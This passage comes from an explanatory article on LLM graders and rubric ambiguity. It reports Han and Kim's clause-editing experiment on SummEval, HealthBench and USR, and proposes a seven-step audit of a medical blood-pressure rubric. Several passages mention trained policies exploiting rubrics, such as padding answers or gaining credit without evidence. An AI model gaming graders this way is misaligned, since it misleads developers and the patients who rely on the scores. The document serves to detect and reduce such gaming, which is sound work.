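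A rise in agreement after these edits would be hard to interpret by itself, because earlier research found that adding examples or context to almost any rubric can raise agreement. Han and Kim therefore included a random-clause control, in which the same editor applied the same instructions to an equal number of clauses chosen at random from outside the disputed group. If agreement had risen as much in the control, choosing the disputed clauses would have contributed nothing.

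The researchers used news summaries (SummEval), physicians' judgments (HealthBench) and conversations (USR). Before grading, they decided to count a change in agreement among graders only if alpha rose by at least 0.05 and the confidence interval excluded zero. The table shows the effect of editing the disputed clauses. For each dataset, they used a different statistic to measure the graders' agreement with people.

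| Dataset | Agreement among graders, against the original | Against the control | Agreement with people, against the original | Against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 | −0.007 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Only the two SummEval gains in agreement among graders met the standard. They show that disagreement can help locate wording that graders interpret differently, since editing other clauses raised agreement much less. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change, and on SummEval, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 contradicted their own earlier scores slightly more often after the edits.

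In all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the random ones. These differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that resolving disputes does harm. The HealthBench result is also weak evidence either way, because the edits covered only 5 of 34 criteria and 15% of the test items.

The editor could not know how the human raters had interpreted a clause. For "ring the surgery", it could write that only the named prescriber counts or that anyone at the surgery does. Either version would make the graders agree, but one would contradict the rubric's author. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between graders to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

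A smaller study did use human ratings. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) compared a model's ratings of classroom chatbot conversations with a person's, then revised the criteria on which the two agreed least to bring the model's ratings closer to the person's. Weighted kappa rose from 0.806 to 0.883. The first round covered only 58 conversations, and wording revised to fix particular disagreements may not work as well elsewhere.

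### An audit of the blood-pressure rubric

The audit below is an original combination of published methods, put together here for illustration. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Check the weights.** Several clinicians rate how necessary each criterion is, and the developer compares their ratings with the weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) made this comparison for 48 human-written rubrics and found that in 10 of them the weights tended to run against the panel's ratings. If anyone compares responses without the weights, identified-first evaluation, which Pan and colleagues proposed, shows when a winner depends on an undeclared trade-off. This step would miss the grapefruit juice, because no criterion mentions it.

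2. **Look for borderline responses before training.** A model writes responses that would satisfy one wording of a criterion but not a close alternative. Doctors, pharmacists and patients judge them, with the option of accepting both verdicts, and the developer calculates the disagreement on each response. This should catch "ring the surgery". It would miss phrases that neither the model nor the developer thinks of, and simulated raters might all share a reading that patients don't.

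3. **Look again at what the policy writes.** At several points in training, at least three graders from different developers judge a sample of its responses. Disputes go to the rubric's author, because dropping the disputed responses would leave the question unresolved. Verdicts on which the graders agree for the same bad reason would escape notice, as would a reading that they share and the author doesn't.

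4. **Separate errors from open questions.** A clinician reads each disputed verdict beside the criterion. For a sample of undisputed credits, the clinician also runs Fan and Yoon's deletion test, which exposes credit without evidence. This relies on the clinician's own reading, and a second clinician may draw the line between error and discretion elsewhere.

5. **Find what tips the grader.** The auditor regrades "ring the surgery" with small changes: "practice" for "surgery", the criterion on its own, the other criteria in a new order, a more confident tone. If the verdict follows the tone, the criterion isn't deciding it. The auditor can find only the influences that he or she thinks to vary.

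6. **Have the author decide.** The author writes down whether the surgery counts, and people who haven't seen the disputed responses label new ones. The developer tests the revised wording against those labels and against a control in which the editor changed other clauses. The rewriting may alter the criterion's meaning in ways that the new labels don't reveal, and the next unclear phrase will need its own decision.

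7. **Measure the effect on the policy.** The developer trains two copies of the policy on opposite verdicts about "ring the surgery" and compares their advice. The results need separate figures for each kind of prompt, since an average can hide the loss of a whole category. During ordinary training, the exploitation rate shows how much new credit a stronger panel rejects. A test on a small model may not predict what a large one learns, and two copies can't show how several disputed criteria interact.

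The number of judgments required would restrict most of this work to a sample. With the 60 cases and 30 simulated raters that Dong and colleagues used in their largest tests, a four-criterion rubric takes 7,200 judgments. At the same rate, 20,000 rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria would take 270 million. A developer could start with heavily weighted criteria that recur across many prompts, because settling how to read those has the most opportunities to influence training.

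### Reasons to leave some discretion in place

Writing every decision into the rubric would give the policy more criteria to satisfy, whether or not satisfying them helps the reader. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly rewarded responses for including things, and the trained policy wrote much longer answers. It is plausible that longer rubrics are easier to exploit, but no experiment described here tested this by varying only a rubric's length. One result points the other way, since Rezaei and colleagues got somewhat better policies by adding criteria. The content of the extra criteria probably matters more than their number.

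Longer rubrics can also make grading less reliable. Han and Kim cite research in which more complex rubrics reduced agreement between people and model graders, and another study in which criteria elaborated by a language model did the same.

Discretion also lets a grader respond to things the rubric's author never considered, such as the doctor's question about which tablet the patient takes. But He and colleagues point out that the value of broad standards in law depends on institutions that guard against misreadings, and training graders have few of those.

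Vague wording is also traditionally defended as a way to help people with different views agree on a text. Dong and colleagues found little support for this. In four public consultations, more ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a separate experiment, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings, while disagreement hardly changed. These statements were about public policy, but people who leave "alarms the reader needlessly" vague so that everyone will approve the rubric may gain less than they expect.

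A developer can keep some discretion and make it easier to audit by giving it its own criterion. The blood-pressure rubric could include "gives harmful advice not covered above (−4)". The grader could then record the grapefruit juice under that criterion, and the response, which had scored 14/14, would lose four points. This criterion has the same limits as any other general one, but its verdict is recorded separately, so an auditor could retrieve every response that lost those points and have a pharmacist read them.
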